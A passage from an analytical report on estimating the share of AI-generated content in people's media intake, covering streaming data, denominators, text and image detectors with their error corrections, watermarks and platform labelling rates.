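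Apple Music's figures suggest that Deezer is not an outlier. In an April 2026 interview covered in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI", but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. This is close to the 0.2% to 0.5% for genuine streams on Deezer. The two companies report very different levels of fraud, with Apple putting stream manipulation below 0.5% of streams, according to 9to5Mac, and Deezer putting it at 8%. Apple may attract fewer bots or catch fewer of them, and the published figures don't show which.

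Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. (The same release includes a survey of what listeners believe they hear.) That 57% measures *reach*, the proportion of people who have come across something at least once, and is a poor guide to how much of their listening is AI-generated. If each newcomer brought 300 tracks and AI tracks were evenly scattered, an AI share of just 0.28% would put at least one in 57% of libraries. In reality, some people probably collect far more AI music than others, which would make the average share higher for the same reach. Saved tracks are also not plays, and people who choose Deezer may care more than most about avoiding AI music. With those reservations, the figure is consistent with AI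 music being present in many libraries but in small amounts.

All the Deezer figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. A broad definition would also count songs that combine a human singer with an AI backing track, or that a producer mixed with AI, but no stream count separates these out. Music may also stay in use unusually long. Because people still play twenty-year-old songs but rarely scroll through posts that old, new AI material should make up a larger share of what they see in a feed than of what they hear on a streaming service.

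### What belongs in the denominator

An intake share also depends on which activities count as intake. Most studies of AI content cover the internet or one part of it, but people also watch television, read books and talk to each other. The following example of one person's day is invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact numbers. The person spends 30 minutes on web pages, 6 of them on AI text, and 90 minutes on social feeds, 18 of them on AI posts. They also read chatbot answers for 10 minutes, listen to music for 60, spend 170 on television and books, and talk with other people for 120. For simplicity, the music, television, books and conversation contain no AI content.

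| Activities included | AI minutes | All minutes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Adding feeds and chatbot answers | 34 | 130 | 26% |
| Adding music | 34 | 190 | 18% |
| Adding television and books | 34 | 360 | 9% |
| Adding conversation | 34 | 480 | 7% |

Someone who wanted an alarming headline could truthfully report 26% for this person, and someone who wanted a calming one could report 7%.

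An online denominator suits claims about online content, such as Europol's 90%, and online activity leaves records that researchers can check for AI content. It is the wrong denominator for a claim about everything a person takes in, because it leaves out most of the day. Time-use surveys can supply the missing minutes, but they don't record how much of the content was AI-generated.

The example fills that gap with zeros, an assumption that gets weaker every year. A television presenter may read out a script that a chatbot drafted. A friend may pass on a chatbot's medical advice in their own words. Office workers may spend hours reading emails and documents that colleagues wrote with AI, and researchers can see almost none of that. So the 7% is a minimum for this person, and the true figure depends on facts that nobody has collected.

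Whether to count music and entertainment depends on what the estimate is for. A study of how people learn about politics would exclude songs and most films, and might include only part of the social feed. A study of how much work artists lose to AI would include songs and films but exclude conversation.

The overall share can change even if the AI share of each activity stays the same. Suppose the person moves 20 minutes a day from web pages to a chatbot. Web pages and feeds are each still 20% AI, but the AI minutes rise from 34 to 50, and the online share rises from 26% to 38%. It helps to report the minutes of AI content alongside the percentage, because the minutes do not depend on what else is counted as intake.

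A population's share also depends on whether researchers average individual shares or pool everyone's time. If one person spends 10 minutes online, 5 of them on AI content, and another spends 300 minutes, 15 of them on AI content, their shares are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. Pooling their time gives 20 minutes out of 310, or 6.5%, because the second person accounts for nearly all the time. Platform totals, including Deezer's stream share, are always pooled, so they reflect heavy users' habits more than the typical person's.

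## Detecting AI text and correcting the count for errors

The calculations so far assumed that we know which items AI generated. For most text we don't, because few writers disclose using AI and the text itself isn't labeled. Researchers therefore run detectors over large numbers of texts and count the ones flagged as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so this count needs a correction, and an error in the correction can affect the estimate far more than the sample size does.

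### Detectors that learn from examples

Most of the large web studies rely on detectors from one company, Pangram Labs. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how they built an early version. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For each document they used in training, they had a language model write a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. For a two-star review of a café, for example, the prompt asked for another two-star review of that café. Without this matching, the detector might have learned which subjects chatbots tend to pick instead of how they write.

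They then trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. Adding more random examples stopped helping after about 40,000 of each kind of text, because most were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained network over their remaining human documents and picked out ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They added these to the training set, along with new AI counterparts, and trained again, repeating this until the network stopped improving. On human documents they had kept aside, the share it wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

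A trained detector works best on text like its training data. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training set, their network wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron as AI-generated, 40 times its average false positive rate on familiar kinds of text.

Later versions of Pangram also use EditLens technology to classify text that is part human and part AI, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

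### Detectors that measure predictability

Binoculars needs no examples of AI writing. Language models write by predicting one token after another, so their output tends to be predictable to other language models. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, measure how predictable a text is by its average surprise. For a text of *L* tokens,

surprise = −(1/L) × sum of log P(token, given all tokens before it)

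where *P* is the probability that a language model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the surprise is 0.69. If it gives every token one in twenty, the surprise is 3.0.

Surprise alone is misleading because it depends on the topic. GPT-4's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist is full of unlikely word combinations, so a detector that doesn't have the request would take it for human writing. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Their solution is to bring in a second, closely related model. At each point in the text they calculate how surprising one model's predictions for the next token are to the other model. The average over the whole text is a baseline for how much surprise a machine would cause there. The Binoculars score is a ratio:

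score = surprise at the actual text / surprise at the other model's predictions

People's word choices usually differ from a model's predictions more than another model's predictions do, so human text scores around 1 and machine text scores lower. Hans and colleagues treat anything below 0.901 as machine-generated. The capybara passage's surprise of 2.20 is high for either kind of text, but its score is 0.73, which implies a baseline of about 3.0.

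The method can misclassify famous texts as machine-written. The US Constitution scores 0.76 because it appeared so often in language models' training data that they can predict it almost word for word. Hans and colleagues tried 11 famous texts, and three scored on the machine side of the cut-off.

### Why the share of flagged texts is not the AI share

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of AI-generated items that a detector flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of human-made items that it leaves unflagged, so 1 − Sp is the false positive rate. Moving the cut-off for flagging an item usually improves one and worsens the other. In Emi and Spero's 2024 test, GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of human ones. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 9% of human texts.

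Even a good detector gives a misleading count when AI text is rare. If AI wrote 2% of 10,000 pages, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.99 would flag 144 of the 200 AI pages and 98 of the 9,800 human pages. About 40% of its 242 flags would be false.

The same detector gives very different results as the true AI share, or *prevalence*, goes up:

| True AI share | Pages flagged, of 10,000 | Share flagged | False flags, as a share of all flags |
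|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 242 | 2.4% | 40% |
| 10% | 810 | 8.1% | 11% |
| 24% | 1,804 | 18.0% | 4% |
| 50% | 3,650 | 36.5% | 1% |

When AI text is rare, the share of pages that the detector flags is too high, because false flags outnumber the AI pages it misses. The two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of about 3.4%, and above that the flagged share is too low.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

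Medical researchers had the same problem with screening tests for disease, and a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 works for text too. Let *q* be the share of texts that the detector flags and *p* the true AI share. The flags consist of AI texts that the detector catches and human texts that it wrongly flags:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

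With the numbers above, *p* = (0.0242 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0142 / 0.71 = 2%, which matches the true share.

The correction needs accurate error rates. When prevalence is low, a small error in the assumed specificity makes the corrected estimate badly wrong. The next table holds sensitivity at 0.72 and varies only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | AI share if 2.42% of texts are flagged | AI share if 18.04% of texts are flagged |
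|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −0.8% | 21.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.6% | 22.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 24.0% |
| 0.995 | 2.7% | 24.5% |

Lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the lower estimate by more than two-thirds, and 0.97 gives an impossible negative share. These changes hardly affect the higher estimate, which depends more on sensitivity. At a specificity of 0.99, the higher estimate would be 29% with a sensitivity of 0.60 and 19% with a sensitivity of 0.90.

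Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the correction to scientific papers. They estimated the false positive rate using papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that Pangram misses almost no AI papers. If it misses some, their corrected share is too low.

### Pages from before ChatGPT as a control

The error rates have to fit the texts under study, and rates measured on test collections may not fit. Visokay and colleagues set the cut-offs of their two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, so that each would wrongly flag 1% of the human text in such collections. They then ran the detectors on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021, when AI wrote hardly any web pages, so nearly every flag had to be false. They measured sensitivity on labelled collections because it requires texts known to involve AI, which a web archive can't supply.

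| Texts | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only web pages, 2019–2021 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bilingual web pages, 2019–2021 | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Fully AI-generated English test texts | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English test texts that people and AI wrote together | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| AI-generated test texts in other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |

Open Pangram's false positive rate on real pages is several times the intended 1%. Bilingual pages, where the archive records English and at least one other language, make up a quarter of the pages in the study, and English-only pages make up more than a third. At these error rates, false flags on the two groups would add nearly 9 percentage points to Open Pangram's raw share. The false flags also cluster on particular websites, which suggests that page templates, rather than the prose, often trigger the detector.

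Some early pages could have contained machine text, so Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the company's newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags on early pages are mistakes.

They also excluded test texts too similar to Open Pangram's training data when measuring its sensitivity. Including them would have raised the measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 0.73 to 0.90 and made the resulting prevalence estimate about a fifth too low.

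### Combining two detectors

Visokay and colleagues do not apply the Rogan–Gladen formula directly. They use a statistical model that estimates the prevalence and the error rates together. For an English page that both detectors score, the probability that both flag it is

p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

with similar expressions for the other three combinations of verdicts. The model lets prevalence vary with a page's language, length, type of address, place in the web's link network and date, and lets specificity vary with all of these except the date. It then weights each group of pages by its size.

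Multiplying the rates in this way is correct only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. They do on human text, where both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English control pages, close to the 5,422 expected from independent errors. On AI text, their misses are moderately correlated (0.27 on the main English test collection). When neither detector flags a page, the model therefore overestimates the probability that a human wrote it, which makes the estimate of AI text too low.

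A bigger weakness is that Binoculars barely works on real web pages. Its sensitivity was between 34% and 73% on the test collections, but under 5% in the control period according to the fitted model. Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the latest snapshots. The result therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 to check its classifications only on old pages.

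### Allowing for drift

Detector error rates from 2021 may no longer hold in 2026, because AI models and the web have both changed. Visokay and colleagues let each detector's sensitivity and specificity shift once after 2021 and then stay constant. Across 15 versions of their statistical model with this shift, the estimated AI share for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%. The version without a shift gave an estimate of 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

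In a pilot on part of the data, they let specificity keep changing from one snapshot to the next. The estimate for the latest snapshots then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed, and the data could not show which version was right. If the share of flagged pages rises, either AI wrote more pages or the detector wrongly flagged more human ones, and nobody has a set of recent pages known to be human to check this against. The pilot also implied that AI text became rarer late in the period, which is hard to believe, so its low figures probably deserve little weight. Still, the published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% leaves out uncertainty about changes in specificity.

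The model's estimates for 2019 also suggest that the interval is too narrow. It estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages that year contained AI text, depending on how well connected the site was. The true figure must have been close to zero, so some false positives apparently remain in the estimates.

The fitted values also imply that Open Pangram detects more than 90% of AI text on recent English pages, although it detected only 72% of fully AI-generated test texts. If its sensitivity on these pages were 72%, the estimated AI share for English-only pages would be roughly 43% instead of 33%. The higher sensitivity is plausible because those test texts come largely from 2023 models, and Open Pangram detected 94% of the texts that people wrote together with current models. But the estimate depends heavily on which of the two test collections better resembles the web.

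### Estimating a whole collection from its words

A researcher who only needs a total can skip the verdicts on single texts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences, where adjectives such as "commendable" had suddenly become more common. Their method has four steps, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, sets out in more detail:

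1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model write reviews from the same kind of instructions.
2. They measured how often each word occurs in the human reviews and in the AI ones.
3. They treated the new reviews as a mixture, with a share α of AI text and 1 − α of human text, and calculated how probable the observed words would be for each value of α.
4. They took the α that makes the observed words most probable.

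They tested the method on mixtures they made themselves, so they knew the true share of AI text. For the real reviews, they estimated that language models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that "notably" is 27.1 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text. Suppose human text contains it once per 100,000 words, AI-edited text contains it 27 times, and a new collection contains it 3.6 times. Then the AI-edited share of the collection is α = (3.6 − 1) / (27 − 1) = 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the human rate in place of the false positive rate and the AI rate in place of sensitivity. Each word is a very weak detector, but averaging over thousands of words and millions of sentences gives a precise estimate.

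Researchers can also apply the mixture method within a single document. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses it to estimate what fraction of a paper's sentences AI wrote. For measuring intake, that fraction is more useful than classifying the whole paper as AI or human.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues use a simpler method, *excess vocabulary*, which needs no AI-written reference texts. From earlier years, they project how often each word would appear in scientific abstracts without AI, then compare that with how often it does appear. If 5% of abstracts would normally contain at least one of a set of marker words and 17% do, the excess is 12 percentage points, so AI must have helped write at least 12% of the abstracts. The true share is higher, because AI can revise an abstract without adding any marker words.

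*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) combines the mixture method with excess words and counts of typical AI keywords. Because fields differ in vocabulary, it also checks the results with a detector, ZeroGPT.

### When people and models change their vocabulary

Both methods assume that human writing has stayed the same or continued on its earlier trend. If people pick up words from chatbots, the methods count the borrowed words as AI text. In the "notably" example, if people now use the word twice per 100,000 words without AI help, the true share is (3.6 − 2) / (27 − 2) = 6.4%, not 10%. Kobak's minimum could then be higher than the true share, because some of the excess comes from people.

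The estimate is too low if newer models use their telltale words less often. If they use "notably" only 14 times per 100,000 words, the true share is (3.6 − 1) / (14 − 1) = 20%, twice the estimate. AI companies can train such habits away once they become well known, and users can ask for text without them. Researchers can measure the new AI rate by generating reference texts with current models, but the human rate has to come from older texts because nobody can be sure which recent ones people wrote alone.

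Groups of writers also differ in their word choices. If researchers in one country already favoured the marker words before ChatGPT, a common baseline for all authors would show AI use where there was none. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by running the mixture method on papers from 2021, where any AI share above zero is an error. It compares the results from a common baseline with those from a separate baseline for each country and field.

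### Short texts, other languages, new models and rewriting

Detectors are less reliable on short texts. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues set a minimum page length for this reason. Dolezal and colleagues call detection intractable in some cases, such as very short texts. Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of control pages of 500 to 900 characters, against 1.3% of those over 1,800 characters. Most social media posts, comments and messages are too short for these methods, and the figures for web pages can't be applied to them.

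Detectors are much weaker outside English. On the non-English test texts, Open Pangram caught 36% and Pangram 4 caught 71%, so the open model missed detectable traces of AI. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' study are in languages that none of their test collections cover, so they had to use one sensitivity for all of them. The estimated AI share of pages without English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the version of the model, while the English-only share barely changes.

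Detectors used to mistake a lot of non-native speakers' English for AI text. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students. A year later, Emi and Spero found no false positives on the same essays. They had also found none in nearly 4,000 school essays by learners of English.

So far, the best detectors have continued to identify text from new models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both Pangram and GPTZero detected every text from three frontier models. Dolezal and colleagues judged detection reliable "for now". But a detector that learns from examples has to keep up with each new generation of models, and a test from one spring is weak evidence of how well it will detect text from models released by the next.

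There is less evidence on deliberate disguise. Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text so that detectors miss it. Pangram claims that Pangram 4 catches AI text in 98.83% of cases across 13 common humanizers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, and *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* reports that detection accuracy falls significantly when people edit AI text or other machines rewrite it. Publishers who disguise their text would lower the flagged share, and a correction based on undisguised test texts would not fully make up for the drop.

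### Who tests the detectors

Vendors report almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists accuracies of 99.98% on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% overall for GPTZero. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 human-written documents, and a false negative rate of 0.34%.

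The vendor's false positive rate holds up fairly well. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 control pages, or about one in 10,000, and with so few flags the difference from the vendor's figure may be chance. The vendor's miss rate does not carry over to other texts. Based on the overlaps that Visokay and colleagues report, Pangram 4 appears to have missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID, a large public test collection, which is nearly 40 times the vendor's figure.

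Independent tests from 2026 mostly agree that Pangram is the most accurate detector and that its false positives are rare. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks it first of seven detectors with an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909, and finds that Originality.ai catches more AI text but wrongly flags more human text. *Synthetic Sources?* found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text would often make no errors on a sample that small. At a prevalence of 2%, 40% of such a detector's flags would be false, as in the first example.

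How testers treat mixed verdicts also changes the error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely gave a false "AI" verdict. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI and the required confidence was lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts a "mixed" verdict on a fully AI-generated text as a miss. Studies that include AI-edited writing need the mixed verdicts, so they can't use the low error rates of the "AI" label.

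Many of the people who evaluate Pangram have ties to it. Pangram staff co-wrote a large study of American newspapers that uses their detector. Visokay and colleagues received free use of the commercial version, though they report that the company had no input into the research. Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all used Pangram's detectors, so their estimates are not independent. If Pangram misjudges some common kind of web page, all three studies probably share the error.

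### Can the total be right when single verdicts are wrong?

Researchers who publish prevalence figures often argue that a detector can be unreliable on individual pages and still estimate the overall percentage well. Bestvater and colleagues make this argument in their work for Pew. They ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3. The detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but both labelled most pages human, and after allowing for chance the agreement was only moderate (0.61, where 1 is perfect). Their overall percentages were still close, and both rose over time. The closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pew team had chosen Open Pangram's cut-off to match the results of Pangram 3.3, and that choice alone would bring the totals together.

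A better test compares detectors from different companies. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compares Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to 88.2% of them, but it labelled 108 of Pangram's AI articles human and only 10 of Pangram's human articles AI or mixed. The AI share in this sample is therefore 50% by Pangram's labels and 40.2% by GPTZero's.

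Real newspapers contain far less AI text than the sample. If Pangram labelled 9% of articles as AI, about the share in which the study detected AI use, GPTZero would flag 78.4% of those and 2% of the rest. That gives 7.1% + 1.8% = 8.9%, almost the same total, even though each detector would leave unflagged about one in five of the articles the other flagged. If Pangram's share were 2%, GPTZero's would be 3.5%. The totals match at 9% because the two kinds of disagreement happen to cancel at that share, and a larger sample would not make them cancel at other shares.

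A total is sound only if the researcher has measured the detector's errors on similar texts and corrected for them. This correction works for a collection but not for a single page. If a detector is known to wrongly flag 4.5% of a group of pages, the researcher can subtract that share from the count without knowing which pages they are. Pew's 10% is uncorrected, but the error seems small. Given the false positive rate of about 1% on its pages from before ChatGPT, the corrected figure would be 9.7% if the detector catches 94% of AI-generated pages and 12.7% if it catches 72%.

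Trends are more reliable than levels. If the detector's error rates stay constant, a rise in the flagged share means a rise in the AI share. For false positives alone to explain Pew's increase from 1% to 10%, the detector would have to flag human writing about ten times as often as it did before. A change that large in under four years is implausible, even though some people may now write more like chatbots.

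Correcting for false positives is harder when the aim is to measure what people read. Open Pangram's false positive rate is highest on the best-connected websites, at 7.9% of English-only control pages, compared with 2.7% on the least-connected. Well-connected sites probably get more readers per page. A researcher who weights pages by audience but subtracts the average false positive rate would therefore subtract too little and overstate the AI share of what people read.

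## Identifying AI images, video and audio

When people share images, video and audio, apps often shrink and compress the files, and people may crop them or take screenshots. Each step can destroy traces of AI generation. Text detectors usually avoid this problem because text keeps its words when someone copies it to another site.

Researchers can run a detector on the content, check for provenance data (a mark or record that the generating software attached), or count the labels that uploaders and platforms display. Provenance data and labels mostly err by missing AI items, while detectors also flag many real photographs as AI.

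### Image detectors in the laboratory and in circulation

Most image detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples, as Pangram is for text. Some learn the faint patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. Others are general-purpose image networks trained further to separate AI images from photographs. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose multimodal model, the kind behind chatbots that accept images, whether AI made a picture.

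In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on images that had circulated online, many of them as apparent evidence of real events. They found 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images through news reports, fact checks and social media posts, keeping only those with a documented origin, such as the creator's disclosure, the original photograph or a published investigation. For comparison, they added 638 credited photographs of similar subjects.

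The table compares four of the detectors on this collection and on two older collections. Synthbuster is a laboratory collection of generator output. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced ITW-SM, which holds 10,000 real and AI images from four social media platforms. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on AI images and its accuracy on real images. Guessing would score 50%.

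| Detector | Score on Synthbuster | Score on ITW-SM | Score on WildAIGC-Bench | AI images flagged in WildAIGC-Bench | Photographs flagged in WildAIGC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 99.8% | 91.3% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | 97.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| OmniAID | 91.6% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| PGC | 80.5% | 75.1% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |

Yu and colleagues' own detector, PE-518, goes from nearly perfect to missing more than three-quarters of the AI images. PGC would flag about 15% of the images in any such collection, whether none or all of them were AI-generated.

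The eight general-purpose models in the test did better than the ten purely visual detectors. On average, they flagged 52% of AI images and 6% of photographs, compared with 28% and 12% for the detectors. The best, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, flagged 60% of AI images and 1.6% of photographs. Part of that advantage may not carry over to ordinary posts, because these models can use background knowledge about an event. For example, one model flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge wouldn't help identify a generated picture of a stranger's kitchen.

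How researchers collect the AI images matters as much as which detector they use. The AI images in ITW-SM come from accounts and communities that openly share generated work, whereas many of those in WildAIGC-Bench had been passed off as real. A person's feed presumably contains both kinds. PE-518's sensitivity on a real feed could therefore be anywhere from about 23% to the much higher level it reaches on openly AI-generated posts, which is too wide a range for a useful correction.

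Weak detectors also make the correction from the previous section sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed error rates. A detector with the average error rates of the visual detectors would flag 13.2% of a feed that is 10% AI and 14.8% of a feed that is 20% AI. If a researcher underestimated the false positive rate by one percentage point, the corrected estimate for the first feed would be 15% instead of 10%. With Gemini's error rates, the same mistake would give 11.5%.

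Running several detectors has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same images. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors labeled the image real. Yu and colleagues also tried pairing a visual detector with a general-purpose model and flagging an image if either one did. Only 35 of 80 pairs had better balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone, because the combination includes the false alarms of both.

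For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues compared the post as it circulated with a crop showing only the picture. Cropping raised the share that visual detectors flagged by 5 percentage points but lowered the share that general-purpose models flagged by 12.8 points. The biggest drop, 44.8 points, came on 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text making the claim. For example, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture of a train because it carried the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted the same picture without the watermark.

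Small edits are the hardest case for detectors. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 AI-edited photographs and their originals, and on 17 of the 20 pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront, then submitted it as proof of clearing a fire hazard. No detector classified both versions of that picture correctly. An estimate that relies on image detectors is therefore closer to a count of wholly generated pictures, even if the researcher meant to include edited ones.

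### Video and sound

Platforms compress shared videos, which removes some of the faint traces that many detectors rely on. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, real and generated, after simulating this compression. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, labeled videos real by default and missed most of the fakes. A researcher who used one of these to measure a feed would greatly underestimate how much of its video is AI-generated.

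*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested 19 detection models on generated clips of events such as wars and disasters. It concluded that current methods still cannot reliably detect realistic AI video, and sharing the clips on social media made detection even less reliable. Crisis footage is only a small part of what people watch, but sharing should also weaken detection of AI video on other subjects.

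AI music is easier to identify on streaming services. Deezer, for example, can scan the file an uploader delivers, before anyone has clipped it or recorded it through a phone. The same song should be much harder to identify as AI-generated in the background of a short video, so Deezer's detector can't readily be used to measure AI music on social media.

### Signed records and watermarks

Software that generates media can attach a record of how a file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for these records, which list the program that made the file and any edits. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued the record. Companies present these records to the public as Content Credentials.

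The provenance record is stored beside the picture in the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format as ways the record can be lost.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose than a signed record because it is part of the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses. Neural networks add a pattern to the pixels, and matching software looks for it later. In the paper's tests, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners withstood common changes to images better than other published methods. The watermark can still degrade, and it reveals less than a signed record. OpenAI has used both on its images since May 2026, so that the watermark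 can remain when the record is gone.

Provenance data tends to undercount AI-generated content. A picture with no mark may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from a file whose mark someone removed. OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists other reasons the company's checking tool may find nothing, such as the picture coming from an older model or from before the company used marks. Many makers of other generators have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*.

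Counting marked pictures can also give too high a figure if the study is meant to cover only those made entirely by AI. SynthID marks pictures that Google's AI altered as well as those it generated, so a holiday photograph with one AI-retouched corner may carry the watermark. The researcher would have to exclude such pictures, and the watermark alone may not distinguish them from wholly generated ones.

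Companies have published totals of watermarked content, but these do not give AI's share of what people see. Gowal and colleagues report that over ten billion images and video frames have a SynthID watermark. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gives a total of over 20 billion watermarked pieces of content. The two figures may not count the same thing, because the first includes individual video frames, and one minute of video at 24 frames a second contains 1,440 of them. Neither total measures how many of the items anyone saw.

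Anyone can now check a file with Google's SynthID Detector. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it covers output from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This growing list makes trends in watermark counts harder to interpret. A count of SynthID watermarks in the same feed would probably have risen between April and June 2026, even if people posted no more AI pictures than before, because OpenAI started using SynthID in May.

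### How often platforms label AI items

Platforms base their labels on uploaders' declarations, provenance data and sometimes their own detectors. The labels can also be hard to find. According to Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)*, Meta shows "AI info" beneath the user's name on fully AI-generated posts, but puts it in a menu for posts that AI only enhanced. A researcher who counts the labels visible in a feed would miss the ones in the menu.

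The cleanest way to measure how often platforms leave AI content unlabelled is to post known AI items and check for labels. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC maintains the news industry's photo metadata standards, and its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) traced many of the labeling failures to incompatible file records.

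| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose AI content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | about 33% | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

Instagram reads the ordinary photo metadata where Meta puts its AI notice, but apparently not the C2PA records that Google and OpenAI use. LinkedIn reads only the C2PA records. Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. If Indicator posted similar numbers of items from each company, a platform that recognises two of the three would label 67%, which is the share that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled.

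Other auditors collect posts that are already online. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. About half of the TikTok posts it identified as AI imagery had a label, as did 3 of the 13 on Instagram (23%). Because the Instagram sample is so small, the true rate there could plausibly be from 8% to 50%.

Each design has a different weakness. Indicator knew that every item was AI-generated, but it chose tools from three companies that all add some kind of mark. AI Forensics examined posts that other people had made with whatever tools they liked, but it first had to recognise them as AI. It would have missed unlabelled posts that looked real, which makes the label rate look higher than it is.

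### From a label rate to an AI share

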